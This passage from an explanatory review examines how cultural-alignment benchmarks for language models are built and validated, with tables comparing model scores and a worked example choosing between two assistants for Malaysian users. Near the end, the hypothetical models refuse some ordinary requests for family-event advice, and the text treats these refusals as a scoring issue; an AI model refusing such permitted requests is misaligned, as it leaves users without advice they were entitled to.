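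Zhou and colleagues recommend aiming for localisation, or adapting a particular product to a particular audience, instead of general cultural competence. A recipe app might need to suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. For a health chatbot, the most important difference between users might be how well they understand medical terms, not their nationality. Localisation is easier to test, though developers would still need many of the same facts about food, money and religious rules.

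### Clichés, translated questions and surveys

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), Branco, Silva and colleagues make a more practical complaint, largely about BLEnD. Many of its questions ask what people usually do, such as what young Spaniards drink at nightclubs. Reasonable people will give different answers, and the researchers think such questions encourage picturesque generalisations like those in tourist brochures.

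They also object to using the same templates everywhere, which can produce unsuitable questions and miss what is distinctive about a place. One question is about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. Such questions may have little effect on the scores, because BLEnD excludes short-answer questions that most annotators couldn't answer.

Translation can add errors. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from 12 Icelandic test sets, mostly of general ability. They found no valid examples in their sample of HellaSwag, a machine-translated test. In a question from another test, the correct answer should have been the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option was the word for the bird. A test that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed examples in the sample. Careful translation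 can therefore fix the language, but a question about Thanksgiving in China would still make no sense.

Branco and colleagues also criticize benchmarks of history, geography and high culture. Web pages cover famous novelists and paintings so well that most models can answer questions about them, so scores differ little between a model adapted to a culture and one that isn't.

One argument against using opinion surveys to measure culture is that opinions vary with class and education, while much of what a group considers its culture doesn't. In Portugal, for example, people love fado music whatever their level of education. Another argument is that a model matched to one country's survey answers could represent only one culture.

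Neither argument is very strong. The Portuguese can share a love of fado and also have distinctive views on family or religion, and whether those views count as culture depends on how culture is defined. Researchers can also use cultural prompting to test whether one model can represent several countries, although this measures how well the model predicts answers more than it measures the model's default values.

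### Replacing habits with checkable facts

As an alternative, Branco and colleagues built Tuguesice-PT, a set of 327 questions about Portugal. Each has one short factual answer that anyone who grew up and went to school there should know, such as the name of the first king. Anyone can check these answers in a reference book, unlike answers about what people drink at nightclubs. The questions don't mention Portugal, because people talking to a chatbot rarely name their own country.

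The researchers compared it with BLEnD-PT, a set of 232 BLEnD questions that they translated into Portuguese and answered themselves. They tested each model first with the question alone, then with an added instruction to assume a Portuguese context. Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for Portuguese.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal |
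|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |

When the models were given only the question, Gervásio led Llama by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT but by less than 2 on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues take this as proof that their design better identifies models adapted to a culture. But once the models were told that the questions were about Portugal, Llama did slightly better than Gervásio, and Gemini's score more than doubled. Tuguesice-PT seems to distinguish models mainly by whether they answer as if the user were Portuguese, rather than by their knowledge of Portugal.

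That assumption is worth measuring, but a model that doesn't make it isn't necessarily misaligned. Brazil has far more Portuguese speakers than Portugal does, so a model asked "Who was the first king?" could sensibly ask which country the user means. The question-writing guidelines also favored questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong, which would lower the scores of general-purpose models in particular.

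Limiting the questions to single-answer facts avoids disputes but leaves out most of daily life. A question about the first king is also hard to distinguish from the encyclopedic knowledge that the researchers criticise. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, so the test depends on their idea of what every Portuguese person knows.

### When names and wording pass for culture

A question can contain clues other than a country's name. Branco and colleagues point out that BertaQA, a test on the Basque Country, mentions local people and places in its questions, which can guide a model towards a Basque answer. Answer options can also give clues, as the embedding shortcut for CulturalBench showed.

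In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues contribute to the apparent cultural content of models' writing. They had 12 models write stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Other AI agents picked out 4,562 cultural markers, such as foods, festivals and place names, and rated how relevant each was to the three cultures. In every language and genre, the markers scored highest for the culture associated with the prompt's language.

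The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the original language of each marker. Its balanced accuracy, which weights the three languages equally, was 0.991 on the original text, compared with 0.333 for guessing. It fell to 0.721 after they translated the markers into English and to 0.558 after they also replaced names with a common token.

The first drop is unsurprising, since anyone can tell Chinese characters from French words without knowing anything about China or France. The second is harder to interpret because removing names can also remove real cultural content. Some names carry such content, while others may be only decoration, like the mention of Beijing in a story set there. Some signal survived both steps, so the differences between languages weren't only in names and spelling.

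The audit's evidence is narrow. Only 6.6% of the stories and news items contained a cultural marker that met the researchers' criteria, and people's relevance ratings agreed only moderately with the automated ones. The audit included no quiz questions, so its figures don't show how much names raise scores on BLEnD or CulturalBench. Benchmark makers could measure this by removing names from questions that still make sense without them and retesting the same models.

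Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found a similar risk in multiple-choice tests, where a model can pick the right option by matching patterns. Their benchmark on the Igbo people draws on indigenous sources and covers six areas of culture, and native speakers verified its content. For most models, cultural knowledge was already poor in English and didn't get significantly worse in Igbo, but the quality of their language did. So a model's fluency in Igbo was a poor guide to how much it knew about Igbo life.

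## Choosing a test and reporting what it shows

Convergent validity means that tests of similar things agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things agree less. For example, two maths exams should rank the same students in roughly the same order, and neither should agree as closely with a spelling test. If opinion surveys and everyday questions both measured a single quality, cultural alignment, models that did well on one should also do well on the other.

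### Whether the two kinds of test agree

Few studies give both kinds of test to the same models, so there is little direct evidence. The most useful is *Fluent but Foreign*, which compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones. It used 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, 66 CulturalBench questions about the two countries, and a set of NormAd stories. It doesn't report correlations between the tests, but anyone can calculate them from its published scores. The table uses the results with default prompts. The two rows with opinion scores cover 11 models and the others cover 12, because the researchers couldn't get GPT-4o's option probabilities.

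| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Match with Indian opinion and match with American opinion | 0.94 |
| CulturalBench on India and CulturalBench on the US | 0.87 |
| CulturalBench on India and NormAd on India, rule given | 0.82 |
| CulturalBench on India and NormAd on India, country only | 0.55 |
| CulturalBench on India and match with Indian opinion | −0.47 |

Models' scores on the same test for two countries agree more closely than their scores on different tests about India. We would expect the reverse if these tests measured how well a model fits India. Models that knew more about Indian customs tended to match Indian opinion less well (a correlation of −0.47), but 11 models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Leaving out one model, Gemma-7B, changes the correlation to −0.83.

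The scoring formula probably explains much of this. GlobalOpinionQA similarity rewards a model for spreading its probability over the options, even if the spread doesn't reflect any knowledge of public opinion. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, and Indian answers are spread widely from "very bad" to "very good". A model that gave all five options (including a refusal) the same probability would score about 0.86 against Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, an Indian model that gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, would score about 0.23. A weak model that spreads its probability widely can therefore score higher than a stronger one that puts nearly all of it on one option.

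Subtracting each model's American score from its Indian score removes some of this effect, because vague answers raise both. *Fluent but Foreign* does this for opinions. If we do the same for CulturalBench, the two differences have a correlation of about −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. So there is no sign that models that lean towards Indian opinion know relatively more about India, but a moderate relationship remains possible.

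*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also tested both values and knowledge, for South Korea. Of the seven models tested, two passed the reference score for matching Korean opinion and three passed the reference score for knowledge. However, the knowledge questions come from school materials and include mathematics, science and English, so they test little knowledge of everyday customs.

Training experiments offer another way to check, since scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training models only on World Values Survey data weakened their factual knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same examples with and without labels for their cultural content, region, topic and task. The labels raised its NormAd score by 8.0 points but lowered its BLEnD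 score by 1.0. The drop may be noise, but a large gain on one culture test doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

A model's cultural knowledge also seems to be a poor guide to whether it answers respectfully. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found a correlation near zero between the two in every model it tested. Most of the knowledge scores were above 80%, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. But respect was slightly lower when knowledge was above 80% than when it was below 20%, which a narrow range can't explain.

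Different measures agree to some extent when researchers use them to compare countries instead of models. Arif and colleagues measured how far apart 43 countries were in three models' internal representations, and compared these distances with the differences in the countries' World Values Survey answers. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, and from 0.23 to 0.44 after the researchers allowed for geography. Models may therefore represent some real similarities between countries even if a model's score on one test doesn't predict its score on another.

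### General ability and noise

The NormAd results above suggest that general ability affects the scores. Prompts that give the rule don't name India, so answering them requires no knowledge of Indian customs. Yet scores on these prompts follow CulturalBench accuracy on India more closely than scores on prompts that name only the country. NormAd's neutral stories, which have no fair answer without the rule, may account for some of the difference. A simpler explanation is that larger and better-trained models do well on both tasks because they are better at reading comprehension and following instructions.

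Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied this problem using published results on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Social scientists often use factor models to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain many test scores. When Kearns fitted one to these results, a single factor dominated. It appeared to reflect mainly the size of the language models, though someone who saw only the correlations might have called it "reasoning".

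Kearns's alternative assumes that a language model's size influences its abilities, and that these abilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. It fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model after accounting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

Model size also seems to matter on culture benchmarks, which Kearns didn't analyse. In *Fluent but Foreign*, the two models with 24 billion parameters got about 80% of the CulturalBench questions on India right, while the four with 7 billion got between 45% and 57%. Anyone who claims that a model is especially good on India should therefore also test it on another country and on something unrelated to culture. If it beats other models by the same amount on every test, it is probably a better model overall.

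Noise has the opposite effect and can hide agreement. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A low correlation between two tests is hard to interpret until researchers have measured how noisy each one is, for instance with the noise-to-signal ratio. If a survey has a reliability of 0.5 and a benchmark 0.8, they will correlate at only 0.63 even if they measure the same thing. In an earlier version of their paper, Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its match with survey data better than its language ability did.

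### What reviews find in current practice

Benchmark makers seldom collect this kind of evidence. In their review of 445 benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others on similar subjects, 32.4% included a human baseline and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same papers, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.524 out of 1.

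The review ends with a checklist of eight recommendations. Most of them apply directly to culture tests:

- Define what the test measures, including what it leaves out.
- Measure only that, and check whether the answer format or the language affects the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole subject, not just those that are easy to collect.
- If the questions come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses.
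- Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Examine the errors to see what caused them.
- Explain why the score supports the claim.

Wu and colleagues define a culture test more specifically, by the group a model should align with, the elements of culture involved, and whether the target is the majority view or a range of views. They sorted 105 benchmarks this way. Social and political relations made up 25.1% of the cultural elements covered, and speech and language 20.9%, so a team building a cooking assistant may have trouble finding a suitable benchmark. In a case study on AI safety in nine Asian countries, they also found gaps between what benchmarks test and the cultural biases that people had identified.

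### Comparing two models for Malaysia

Suppose a company wants to launch an assistant that advises people in Malaysia about family events, such as what to bring to a colleague's wedding, and has to choose between models A and B. The team can test the claim that adults in Malaysia find A's advice in Malay about family events acceptable more often than B's. The broader question of which model is better aligned with Malaysian culture is too vague to test.

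Most existing tests can't be the main evidence for that claim. A model could match Malaysian opinion on religion and still recommend an embarrassing gift. CulturalBench is more relevant, but with an average of 38 questions per country it can only help rule out a very weak model. Even good quiz results may not carry over to writing. Sarvam-M got 79% of the CulturalBench questions on India right, but when it suggested text to Indians writing about their favourite food or public figure, 92% of its first suggestions, including pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian.

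The team therefore collects 400 realistic requests about weddings, funerals, visits and holidays from a pilot with local users. It keeps the requests private so that developers can't train on them.

Before running either model, the team writes down the exact prompts, the settings, the scoring rule and the smallest difference that would affect its choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* recommends pre-registration, which means publishing such a plan with a date or giving it to someone independent. If A and B were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, running ten independent comparisons instead of one planned one would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

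The team writes each request in three ways and gives both models the same randomly chosen version. Raters see the two answers in random order, without the models' names. The team then checks whether model A leads on each of the three versions.

Repeating the same questions many times is no substitute for asking more questions. *Fluent but Foreign* asked each CulturalBench question 120 times, using all 24 orders of the options, which is a good way to cancel out a model's preference for one position. But it reports a drop from 81% to 79% on the India questions as statistically significant. That seems possible only if its test treated all 5,520 replies as independent, although they came from 46 questions. If the aim is to generalise to other questions about India, the margin of error for one model's score is about 12 points.

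People from Malaysia judge the answers because a language model, though cheaper, might score them too high. *DIWALI* (2025), which tested how well models adapt texts for Indian readers, found that two small model judges gave higher scores for cultural relevance than five human evaluators did. The team recruits Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians, including people from Sabah and Sarawak, because what is suitable at a wedding may differ between communities. Five people judge each answer, and it passes if at least three find it acceptable.

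Lee and colleagues used some useful safeguards in their South Korean survey. They included questions with an obvious answer to catch careless participants, and repeated some questions in different words to check consistency. They also weighted the responses to match the population. People aged 60 and over made up 19.96% of the population but 11.47% of the respondents, so a weight based on age alone would count each of their answers about 1.74 times (19.96 / 11.47).

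Now suppose that A's advice passes for 312 of the 400 requests (78%) and B's for 284 (71%). Both pass on 252 requests, only A on 60, only B on 32 and neither on 56. Since both models answered the same requests, the margin of error depends on the ones where they differ:

difference = (60 − 32) / 400 = 7.0 points

95% margin = 1.96 × √(60 + 32 − (60 − 32)² / 400) / 400 = 4.6 points

A's lead is therefore probably between 2.4 and 11.6 points. With only 38 requests and the same pattern of results, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and the team wouldn't be able to tell which model was better. The calculation accounts for the choice of requests but not the choice of raters, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

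How the team counts refusals could change the result. Suppose A refused 4 requests and B refused 20, and the team's plan counted each refusal as a failure. Leaving refusals out would raise A to 78.8% and B to 74.7%, reducing the gap to about 4 points, which might be within the margin of error. The team should report results with and without refusals, because getting no advice is a different problem from getting bad advice.

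A fair conclusion would be: "On 400 requests in Malay about family events, adults in Malaysia found A's advice acceptable 7 percentage points more often than B's (margin of error 4.6 points), partly because A refused less often." This is enough to choose A for this product. It doesn't show that A shares Malaysian values, or that it would do better in Tamil or on questions about office etiquette.

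Other claims about the same models would need different tests. For each one, the team should decide in advance what result would make it drop the claim:

| Claim | Test it needs | Result that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers are closest to Malaysian opinion | Survey questions with no country in the prompt, compared with many countries | Reversing the options makes another country the closest |
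| It can predict Malaysian opinion | Survey questions that name Malaysia, compared with the full distribution of answers | The average of all countries predicts Malaysian opinion just as well |
| It knows Malaysian customs | New short-answer questions with answers from several communities | A second group of local people rejects many of the accepted answers |
| It adapts its advice to Malaysia | Open requests judged by local people | It gives the same advice when the request comes from another country with different customs |
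| It is especially good on Malaysia | The same kind of test for Malaysia and other countries | It leads other models by just as much everywhere |
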